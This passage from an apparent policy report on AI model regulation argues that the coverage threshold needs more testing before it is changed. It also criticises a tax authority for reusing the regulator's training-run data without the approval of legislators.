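The rule now covers three and a half times as many developers as in 2027, and 13 of the 15 newly covered models that the regulator tested lacked the dangerous abilities that justified the rule. This suggests that the threshold is too low. But the other two had such an ability, and so did one model below the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold would exempt most of the developers, but it would probably also leave all three dangerous models uncovered. Because the regulator tested only 15 models, the true share of dangerous ones among those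 newly covered could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. The regulator should therefore test more models before asking legislators to change the threshold.

In the meantime, it could lighten the duties on developers whose models are far from the frontier and have passed the tests. Kumar and Manning similarly propose that governments make the burden more proportionate for less risky models.

The tax authority's access is the clearest case of creep in the table, although it involves only four inquiries. The law was meant to find dangerous training runs, but officials used it to investigate companies' taxes under an agreement that nobody outside government had seen. The original-purpose share stayed above its alarm level because the tax authority mostly relied on data that the regulator had already collected. The government may have good reasons to catch tax evaders this way, but it should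 have to present them to legislators, and stop sharing the data if they do not vote to allow it.
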